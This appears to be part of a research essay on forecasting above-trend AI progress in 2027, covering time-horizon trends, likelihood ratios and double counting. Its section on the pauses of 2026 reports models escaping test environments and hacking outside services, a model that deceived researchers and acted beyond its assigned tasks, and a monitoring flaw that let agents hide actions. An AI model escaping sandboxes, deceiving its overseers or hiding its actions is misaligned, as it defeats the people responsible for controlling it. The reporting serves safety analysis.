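The same arithmetic limits how much credibility a forecaster should lose when an acceleration doesn't arrive. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz thinks people who took a transformation in 2027 seriously should lose only some credibility if the year passes normally, though he expects some people to call them all "discredited". Suppose one forecaster gives an above-trend year a 30% probability and another gives it 3%. An ordinary year favours the second by 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1, while an above-trend year would favour the first by 10 to 1.

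### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt changed his forecast substantially twice in about eight months, the first time partly because of a missing sign. At the start of 2025, he saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year and gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029. Very fast progress might have meant an 8-hour time horizon on METR's tasks by August, as a result of much more reinforcement learning and successful large training runs.

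That didn't happen. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (20 August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but he saw no very large jumps. The data also fitted a one-time bump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a rate closer to the old one. He expected doublings to take around 170 days over the next two years, and he lowered his earlier 25% estimate to about 15%.

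He based his lower figure on how long each step towards automating AI R&D would take. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. To reach that by the start of 2028, the length of tasks it could complete would have to double every 96 days on average, which he thought about 25% likely. Fully automating research engineering would then probably take substantially more than another year, and automating the rest of AI R&D a further 3 to 18 months. Without a breakthrough, that left little time before 2029.

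The missing 8-hour horizon is weaker evidence against an ordinary above-trend year than it seems, according to a rough calculation from Greenblatt's figures. He expected doublings every 170 days to bring the horizon to two weeks (80 working hours) around the start of 2028, which implies about 2.4 hours in August 2025. Working back from there at 135 days per doubling gives about 43 minutes in January. To reach 8 hours by 20 August, the horizon would have had to double every 67 days, three times as fast as the historical rate. Even at twice the historical rate, it would have reached only about 3.3 hours by then.

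The absence of an 8-hour horizon was therefore strong evidence that the pace had not tripled, but almost no evidence against a doubling. Progress in 2025 was already nearly 1.6 times the historical rate when he lowered his forecast. The lower forecast was consistent with that pace because he was forecasting full automation by a certain date, which seemed to need faster progress than he had measured.

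Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from early April 2026, later put the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months, or about 107 days, which is nearly twice the historical pace. If 135 days was right up to 20 August, the horizon must have doubled about every 78 days for the rest of the year. New estimates for older models could also explain part of the difference.

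Two models released after the August post, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, had performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. He thought this could have been ordinary variation, but Opus 4.6 then beat his expectations again. AI systems had also completed software projects that would take people months or years, as long as they could easily check their own work. Claude, for example, had written a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) almost entirely on its own. Greenblatt also expected a substantial increase in training compute in 2026, mostly for pretraining, and gains from better scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work on a large task.

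He raised his estimate of the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. He had previously expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, because 2025 had benefited from easy gains in reinforcement learning and from higher spending per task. Now he expected 2026 to be a good deal faster. He has been right so far on the ECI, where the gain in 2026 had already passed 2025's by November. He also saw some evidence against faster progress, because the models still had poor judgement in many areas, and their judgement was improving more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks.

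The first revision roughly halved the odds and the second doubled them. The two almost cancel out, because the start of 2029 and the end of 2028 are the same date. A footnote gives his newer figure for full automation as perhaps 26%, one percentage point above his original estimate. Lowering the estimate in August 2025 was reasonable given the data available then, which didn't include Opus 4.5.

The size of the cut is easier to question. A reader replied that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, which would make the release weak evidence of what the company could build. Greenblatt had noted that GPT-5 probably didn't use a much better pretrained model, but he took this as a sign that OpenAI expected weak returns from pretraining. His forecast of a 170-day doubling time looks like the weakest part. It was slower than the rate he had just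 measured, so it relied heavily on treating o3 as a bump. For the rest of the year, the horizon doubled about twice as fast as he had forecast.

He himself identifies a different error. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas to be about 4 times as long as those on METR's tasks, but by the spring they seemed about 20 times as long. A sign can therefore be missing from the measure a forecaster watches even when it is already visible in another kind of work.

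80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes scepticism about short timelines in 2025. Then, in early 2026, many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. They were mostly reacting to the same few models, so a forecaster who has already counted those models should raise the probability of above-trend progress only slightly because the experts changed their minds.

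### The pauses of 2026

Progress can also slow because companies choose to slow it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company responded by immediately ceasing to run frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then allowed this again in a more limited form.

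OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the large run to 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

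OpenAI paused a second time in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

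OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done (*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, Bloomberg, 2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

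| Company | What stopped | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days, to 1 October |
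| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; successor released on 17 November |

OpenAI's two training pauses total 25 days. If every leading company had stopped all its research for that long, the frontier would have lost about one ECI point at the usual rate of progress. The actual loss was probably smaller, since competitors kept working and OpenAI continued some of its own work. But the 25 days don't include all of the disruption. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of its Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems.

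Some of the new safeguards also use compute for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. If a company had to reduce its training compute by a factor of 1.2 to free up compute for monitoring, the accounting equation implies a one-time loss of 0.7 points, almost as much as a 25-day stop.

Only a much longer pause by several companies would have a large effect on a yearly forecast. The table below assumes a complete stop by every leading company and a standard deviation of 4 points:

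| Length of the stop | Chance of 22.5 points at the usual 15 a year | Chance at double the usual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3% | 97% |
| 25 days | 2% | 91% |
| 3 months | 0.2% | 50% |
| 6 months | Under 0.1% | 3% |

If the rate of progress has doubled, a six-month stop would make the year look ordinary, but a 25-day stop would hardly matter. A forecaster for 2027 therefore needs the probability of a long stop more than that of another short one. Short stops look fairly likely. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening as models become more capable, not just a reaction to one breach. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched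 all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

### Slower research or later releases

A training pause can slow research, but a cancelled release may only hide progress from the public. OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the launch, and could use what it had learned to build GPT-6.2. If a company delays a finished model by three months but continues its research, the frontier returns to its old trend line when the company releases that model or a better one. If all research stops for three months, the frontier stays 3.75 points below the old line after work resumes, unless companies make up the lost time.

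The effect of a delay on a calendar-year forecast depends on its date as well as its length. Moving a launch from December to January shifts any gain from that model into the next year, while moving it from October to November leaves the year's gain unchanged. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra could reduce the 2026 gain only if the model would have scored higher than every other model released by 31 December.

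A company can use a model in its own research before releasing it. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5. These were informal self-reports, which tend to be too high, but they suggest that research can speed up before public scores do. The public record rose slowly up to 1 September and jumped soon after, so a forecaster working just before the jump could easily have taken the slow rise as evidence against a fast year.

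Pausing internal use of a model slows research because researchers lose their AI assistants. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use as well as training. If AI has doubled the speed of research, removing it for a month halves that month's progress, even if everyone keeps working. As companies automate more of their research, this kind of pause will slow them down more.

Pauses can also make other signs harder to interpret. For example, Naam argues against an imminent acceleration by citing the slow growth in task length inside OpenAI from June to October. Both of OpenAI's training pauses fell within those months, and the company had also restricted its agents' access to tools. The pauses lasted 25 days in total, only about a fifth of the period, so they probably can't fully explain the slow growth, but they make it weaker evidence about what the technology can do.

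It's best to judge a slowdown by what companies stop doing, since a call to slow down may have no immediate effect. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. METR was investigating Anthropic's own acceleration at the time, as ETV Bharat points out. Amodei has since published a second essay, with proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

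The perplexity of base models could help outsiders detect hidden progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and a base model has been through pretraining but not the later stages. OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. If companies reported these figures regularly, including for unreleased models, outsiders could see whether pretraining had slowed or only the releases had. The measure would still miss gains from reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused.

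### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Some forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AIs doing its research than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Greenblatt's spring forecasts include ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive policies to slow AI down, which he admits may be a mistake.

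A conditional forecast helps judge how fast the technology could improve. But a question about the published ECI resolves on what companies release, so it needs an unconditional forecast. Multiplying the conditional probability by the chance of no slowdown would give an accurate one only if slowdowns were equally likely in fast and ordinary years.

Pauses and delays probably aren't independent of fast progress, because fast progress can bring about the safeguards and pauses that slow it down. OpenAI tightened its controls partly because Astra might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI, and the company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already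 met it.

Suppose there would be a 30% chance of an above-trend year if nobody slowed down. Suppose also that companies or governments would impose a slowdown long enough to prevent it in 40% of those fast years, and would impose one in 10% of the others. The unconditional probability is then:

0.30 × 0.60 = 18%

The average chance of a slowdown across all years is 19%. Multiplying 30% by the remaining 81% gives 24%, which is too high.

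The wording of the condition also matters. In this example, the probability of above-trend progress is 30% if nobody could slow down, but 22% (0.18 / 0.81) in a year when nobody happens to slow down, because slowdowns are more likely in years that would otherwise be above trend. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are closer to the first condition.

A slowdown can explain why a conditional forecast predicted too much progress, but not why it predicted too little. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In August, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large, assuming the fastest feasible pace. The pauses that summer could only have made such a speed-up less likely, so they can't explain the error.

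The forecasts for 2027 could be harder to judge. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, and if companies agreed to one, the absence of a Superhuman AI Researcher by December would be weak evidence about whether the forecast had been right. Without a pause, people would argue instead about what counts as a "substantial" slowdown. A forecaster could define that in advance, for example as a stop of at least three months at two or more leading companies. None of the pauses in 2026 would have met that standard.

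## Turning the evidence into one probability

The published probabilities closest to a forecast for 2027 cover several years and use other measures, so a forecaster has to convert them before comparing them with the starting estimate of 15%. The forecaster then raises or lowers the odds based on evidence about research speed and pauses. The arithmetic is short, and most mistakes come from counting overlapping evidence more than once.

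### The METR pilot in detail

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether effective compute would grow at three times its 2018–2024 pace over some two-year period before 2029. For example, if effective compute grew ninefold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow 729-fold (9 × 9 × 9) in each of the two years.

Participants had to compare two models by imagining a team that had the algorithms available when the earlier model was developed and about three months to adapt them to more compute. The gain in effective compute is the factor by which that team would have to increase its compute to match the later model. No single benchmark covers models so far apart, so the question relied on a hypothetical panel of experts to judge the models' relative economic value.

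All eight specialists had some experience of forecasting AI trends. One had a doctorate in computer science, another had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three more had done machine learning research. The ten superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament or earned high accuracy scores on a public forecasting site. Their median answers were:

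| Probability of a tripled pace before 2029 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With no further information | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The second row shows how much weight each group would give to such a result. The superforecasters' odds rise from 8:92 to 18:82, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. The specialists' ratio is 1.03, so they barely update. They may already have expected AI to pass this test, or individual answers may have changed without much effect on the median of the eight. METR concludes that seeing how AI does on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement between the groups.

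Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many participants already expected this to happen by 2027. The specialists thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Both groups thought a big acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that post-training was the most likely source of faster progress.

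The survey has serious limits. Participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, so recruiting a few different people could have changed some results a lot. The specialists generally thought a tripling implied AGI, but the superforecasters were split, so the two groups may have been picturing different events. They also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%, and assuming a tripled pace didn't close that gap.

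A tripling is less extreme than it sounds, because the baseline ends just before progress sped up. If ECI points rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, and the pace of about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 also held from 2018, a tripling means 25 points a year, which is 1.7 times the recent pace of 15. Over two years that would be 50 points, compared with the frontier's rise of about 37 from just before o1's release in December 2024 to Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The conversion is rough, since Epoch AI's scores from before 2022 are too sparse to check it.

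### Superexponential growth

Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed about the probability of a similar event. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected METR's time horizon to double every 170 days. In a footnote to his Redwood Research post, he gave a 10% or 15% chance that superexponential growth would halve the average doubling time to 85 days before AI could complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%.

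Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, argues that time horizons must eventually grow this way. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same time, never reaches infinity. Growth could be superexponential even if AI didn't speed up research, because a system that can notice and repair its own mistakes during a month of work may need few new skills to do a year of work.

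Greenblatt expected the effect to come later, partly because METR's data already covered a decent number of doublings and a constant doubling time still fitted them well. He also thought people need new skills to go from a week's work to several months' work, but few more to go from months to years. He expected the need for new skills to drop off at longer tasks for AI than for people. By April 2026 he had seen superexponential growth on software tasks that AI can easily check, somewhat earlier than his median guess. A reply to his Redwood Research post argues that AI did well on these tasks partly because they are easy to split up and delegate, so the same growth may not appear in other work.

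The disagreement says surprisingly little about a single year. Greenblatt's trend put month-long tasks about four years away, which is 8.6 doublings of 170 days. To fit them into two years, each doubling would have to take about a fifth less time than the one before, starting with 170 days, then 136, then 109:

| | Doublings at a constant 170 days | Doublings if each takes a fifth less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
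| First year | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Second year | 2.1 | 6.3 |

Over the two years, progress is about twice as fast as the trend, but in the first year it is only 1.2 times as fast. Kokotajlo could be right about the two-year average and still lose a bet on an above-trend first year.

Whether progress counts as above trend also depends on the baseline and the measure. A doubling time of 85 days is half of Greenblatt's 170 but almost the same as METR's trend since 2024 of 89 days. Time horizons could also start growing much faster while the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, if each point starts to bring a larger increase in task length. A forecaster who uses the ECI therefore shouldn't adopt either man's percentage unchanged.

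### From several years to one

The simplest conversion spreads a probability evenly over time. From the pilot's publication to the end of 2028 is 3.4 years. If the yearly chance *h* is constant, a total of 20% means

1 − (1 − *h*)^3.4 = 0.20, so *h* ≈ 6%

The superforecasters' 8% gives about 2% a year. Neither result is a probability for 2027, because the event is defined over two years. If 2027 brought an ordinary 15 points and 2028 brought 35, the event would occur even though 2027 wasn't fast. A single year of 25 points, which is above 22.5, wouldn't be enough if the years before and after it were ordinary.

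The chance is also unlikely to be constant, since AI's contribution to research has been growing. Suppose the chance is 1% for a window ending in 2026, 5% for one ending in 2027 and 15% for one ending in 2028, each assuming no earlier window qualified. The total is again 20% (1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.85), but a constant 6% would be far too high for 2026 and far too low for 2028.

Forecasts that give probabilities for several dates need less guesswork. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a web summary of Greenblatt's April post, lists his probabilities for AI R&D parity, the point at which a company would lose less by firing its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020. He gives 7% by the end of 2026, 19% by the end of 2027 and 30% by the end of 2028. (The original Redwood Research post confirms the 30%.) His figures imply a 12% chance that parity arrives during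 2027, or 13% if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026 (12 / 93). Parity could arrive in a year of ordinary progress, so neither figure is the probability of above-trend progress in 2027.

A full distribution for the end of one year is more useful. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* forecasts a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. As a starting point, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite METR's December 2025 estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

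A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the median and the upper figure, gives a probability for any baseline. METR's long-run trend is a doubling every 207 days. To grow 1.5 times as fast, the horizon had to reach about 31 hours, which the forecast implies was 33% likely. Twice the long-run pace required 58 hours, which was about 7% likely. Against the faster trend since 2023, 1.5 times the pace required about 90 hours, which was only about 1% likely. The same beliefs could therefore support an answer of 33% or 1%, depending on the baseline.

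### Updating the 15% for 2027

Suppose that early in 2027 a forecaster sees good evidence that AI has sped up research at several companies, and considers it twice as probable in an above-trend year as in any other. Later, the leading companies pause for long enough to halve the odds. All the ratios here are illustrative:

| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
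| Start | – | 0.176 | 15% |
| Evidence of faster research | 2 | 0.353 | 26% |
| Prolonged pause | 0.5 | 0.176 | 15% |

The forecaster can check the ratio of 2 by working out what chance of a doubling in the rate of progress it implies. Most of the 15% came from an assumed 25% chance that the rate doubles during the year. If nothing else changed, that chance would have to rise to about 49% to bring the forecast to 26%. Someone who sees the evidence and still considers a doubling clearly less likely than not should use a lower ratio.

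It also helps to ask how often the same evidence would appear in an ordinary year. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reviews some of Anthropic's evidence, including a rise in Claude's success rate on hard, open-ended programming tasks from 10% to about 75% in nine months. Models improve quickly in ordinary years too. If the chance of such a result is 90% in an above-trend year and 75% in any other year, seeing it multiplies the odds of an above-trend year by only 1.2.

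In a test of research judgement, Claude Mythos Preview would have suggested a better direction 64% of the time when Anthropic's researchers thought they had gone the wrong way, and 20% of the time when they thought they had chosen well. An AI judged which directions were better. It is much easier to improve on choices that people admit were mistakes than on their choices in general. A rise in the 20% figure would deserve a higher ratio than a rise in the 64% figure, because better choices of experiment would speed up research more directly.

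A big jump in scores can also be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration. Wiblin, too, thinks the jump at Mythos came from the model's size, and he expects companies to train a new largest model every year or two as they get more chips. If he's right, such models would be fairly common even in years of ordinary progress, so news of one shouldn't move a forecast much.

The ratio for a pause depends on its length. In the calculation behind the 15%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, a five-week stop by every leading company lowers the chance of 22.5 points to about 8%, which roughly halves the odds. A three-month stop lowers the chance to about 2%, a ratio near 0.13, so using 0.5 would greatly understate its effect.

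Those figures assume that pauses are equally likely at any rate of progress. If fast progress makes them more likely, news of a pause is also evidence of fast progress. Suppose a pause is twice as likely in a year when the rate doubles. News of a pause then raises the chance of a doubling from 25% to 40%, and the probability after a five-week stop is about 13% instead of 8%.

A pause that hasn't happened yet needs different treatment. In December 2026, a forecaster with strong evidence of faster research might give 26% for a 2027 without a long pause and 15% for a 2027 with one. If a long pause is 20% likely, the forecast is a weighted average:

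0.80 × 26% + 0.20 × 15% ≈ 24%

Applying the full ratio of 0.5 in advance would treat the pause as certain.

The next table shows results for different inputs. The starting value of 6% comes from the earlier calculation with a smaller trend break, and the starting value of 26% comes from the one with a more likely break.

| Ratio for research evidence | Long pause (ratio 0.5)? | Start at 6% | Start at 15% | Start at 26% |
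| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | No | 7% | 17% | 30% |
| 1.2 | Yes | 4% | 10% | 17% |
| 2 | No | 11% | 26% | 41% |
| 2 | Yes | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| 4 | No | 20% | 41% | 58% |
| 4 | Yes | 11% | 26% | 41% |

The results run from 4% to 58%, so the forecast is still imprecise, but the method shows where two people disagree. If one says 11% and the other 41%, they may have read the research evidence the same way and disagree only about how often trends break.

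### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence would be just as informative after the forecaster had seen the others. Signs of fast AI progress often don't meet this condition because they come from the same model.

Suppose that one company has an unusually strong internal model in 60% of above-trend years and 30% of other years. Three signs each have a 90% chance of appearing when it has such a model and a 10% chance when it doesn't: high uplift in a staff survey, a jump in the share of AI-written code, and a jump in revenue. Taken alone, each sign is 1.7 times as likely in an above-trend year as in another year. Multiplying the three ratios gives 5.0, which raises a 15% probability of an above-trend year to 47%.

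The correct probability is 26%. Together, the three signs can at most show that the model exists, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.30 = 2. After the first sign, the others mostly confirm what the forecaster already believes.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts raise this problem. The group used time horizons, coding uplift and revenue to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, and the three methods gave similar dates. It took this as a somewhat encouraging sign that its forecasts were robust. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo describes the three answers as independent and says they make him slightly more confident.

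The three methods are only partly independent. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and the methods use one model with shared assumptions about compute. According to a footnote, the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and Eli Lifland had seen the results of a simpler uplift calculation before choosing his inputs. Better models also raise both uplift and revenue. A small increase in confidence seems defensible, but the methods' agreement deserves much less weight than agreement among three separate teams with different data would.

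The group combines its methods with a weighted average, which avoids the worst of the double counting. If three overlapping methods give 20%, 25% and 30%, their equally weighted average is 25%. Starting from 15% and treating each estimate as independent evidence would give more than 50%.

Spending by technology companies overlaps with other evidence too. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest. Their forecasts justify the spending, and people then cite the spending as evidence for the forecasts.

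### Growth already in the trend

News that training compute is still growing fivefold a year has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the baseline already includes that growth. Using a ratio of 2 would raise the probability to 26% even though the trend had not changed.

Better research tools can lead forecasters to make the same mistake. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code libraries. By Wiblin's account, this gain in productivity only kept progress roughly constant. AI assistance that saves time is a reason to expect an above-trend year only if it is adding more than earlier tools did over the baseline years.

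The AI Futures Project had to correct an error of this kind in August 2026. Its model had treated the current rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI, and then added AI's help on top. This made its forecasts too early. To see the effect on a yearly forecast, suppose AI already makes progress 1.18 times as fast and will make it 1.5 times as fast in 2027. Multiplying the observed 15 points by 1.5 gives 22.5. The correct calculation first removes the existing help:

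15 / 1.18 × 1.5 ≈ 19 points

With a standard deviation of 4, the error turns a 20% chance of reaching 22.5 points into 50%.

A forecast can also already include the effect of a reason to expect faster progress. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote that more useful AI would speed up progress that year, but warned in a footnote against double counting because his timelines already included this effect. Reasons to expect slower progress can be double counted too. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project considers whether AI's poor judgement and unreliability might delay an Automated Coder. These problems have already reduced the uplift that companies measure, so extrapolating that uplift accounts for them. He would expect a further slowdown only if judgement and reliability improve more slowly than the models' technical skills and become the main constraint.

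### Changing the measure midway

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in the first quarter of 2026 for several reasons. It switched to version 1.1 of METR's time horizon test, added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The new models' results were evidence about AI progress, but the switch to another version of the test changed how that progress was measured. A reader who sees only the new forecast can't tell how much each change contributed.

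As with revisions of the ECI, a modest change can matter for a one-year question. If a new version raised the newest model's time horizon by 20% and left older models' horizons unchanged, it would add about a month of apparent progress at a doubling time of 120 days. The safest approach is to keep using the version named in the question until the question resolves.

Switching to a different measure during the year is more tempting, and it raises the chance of finding above-trend progress. If the ECI looks ordinary in September but time horizons or revenue have grown unusually fast, a forecaster may decide that one of those was the better measure all along. Suppose three measures each have a 15% chance of showing an above-trend year. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 39% (1 − 0.85³). They aren't independent, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above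 15%. A forecaster who wants to count all three should ask about "at least one of three" from the start.

### Simulations, panels and markets

A forecaster can also build the probability from possible causes instead of multiplying ratios. The small model below assumes a 30% chance that AI's coding uplift was already 4 in August 2026, and a 70% chance that it was 1.2. The expected gains for 2027 are then about 22 and 16 points, as calculated earlier. A three-month stop by all leading companies removes a quarter of the gain. The model gives such a stop a 30% chance if uplift is high and 10% if it is low:

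| Uplift | Three-month stop? | Chance of this case | Chance of 22.5 points in this case | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | No | 21% | 48% | 10.1% |
| 4 | Yes | 9% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1.2 | No | 63% | 5% | 3.2% |
| 1.2 | Yes | 7% | Under 1% | Under 0.1% |

The contributions add up to about 14%. Because one model covers both uplift and pauses, the forecaster can make a pause more likely when progress is fast. The total leaves out breaks from other causes, such as a new training method. Adding the full 25% chance of a break would count automated research twice, because that 25% already includes breaks that automated research could cause.

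A Monte Carlo simulation does the same with thousands of cases. For each case, a computer draws every input at random from a range, calculates the year's gain and records whether it reaches 22.5 points. The share of cases that reach 22.5 points is the probability, but only if the ranges describe what the forecaster believes. Tadepalli's ranges weren't meant to do that.

A simulation's assumptions can be wrong even when they are easy to inspect. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of its inputs rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Its improvements over the group's earlier model moved the median date for full coding automation by 3 to 5 years, more than new evidence about AI did. The group therefore adjusts the model's results by hand. In August 2026, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 using Halstead's inputs, and he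 lowered it to 60%, partly because the model might be missing something.

Expert panels can draw on knowledge that nobody has put into a model, but their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median dates for two similar-sounding milestones, machines that outperform people at every task and the full automation of labour, were 69 years apart. Wording is less likely to affect the answers when the question is about a published ECI score.

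A panel's median can also hide a minority whose views matter most when forecasting an unusual year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions from late 2025 for a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a top score of 33% by the end of 2030, which soon proved too low, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. If three quarters of a panel give an above-trend year a 5% chance and the rest give it 50%, the median is 5% but the average is about 16%. Publishing the full distribution of forecasts would let readers see the split and judge the minority's reasons.

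Prediction markets combine opinions through prices. If a contract pays $1 when the ECI rises by at least 22.5 points in 2027, a price of 24 cents implies a probability of roughly 24%. Anyone who thinks the chance is 15% expects to profit by selling. Markets react to news faster than yearly surveys, and Sarma and colleagues say forecasting platforms are well calibrated on clear, short-term questions. They are less confident about long-term questions, which tie up traders' money for years, and about markets with so few traders that one wealthy participant can move the price.

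A yearly ECI question avoids the long wait, though it might attract few traders. If an active market existed, its price could reasonably replace the 15% as the starting point. A forecaster who started from that price should update only on evidence that traders had missed or misjudged. Traders would already have read about the year's new models, staff surveys and pauses, so multiplying the market's odds by the ratios for that news would count it twice.

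## How one-year forecasts have fared

Comparing published forecasts for 2025 and 2026 with the results shows how one-year forecasts go wrong. Some forecasters extended the wrong trend, some left too narrow a range around the trend, and some chose a measure that stopped being useful before the year ended. A wider range helps with ordinary surprises, but not when the best models have become too capable for the test to measure their progress.

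### The survey for 2025

In late 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the group as fairly junior, with high expectations. Of the 73% who claimed professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. This group was probably more likely than most to overestimate a year's progress.

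On five benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecasts were mostly close:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual gain / forecast gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
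| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

Forecasters made their biggest error on Cybench, where their predictions were too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they wrote and thinks that some hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Many also expected companies to hide good results, because a high score on a hacking test would bring scrutiny. Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, partly because they expected scores to climb quickly to the test's ceiling. They predicted 88%, which was ambitious because all the models Epoch AI had run on the test had together solved only 87% of the problems.

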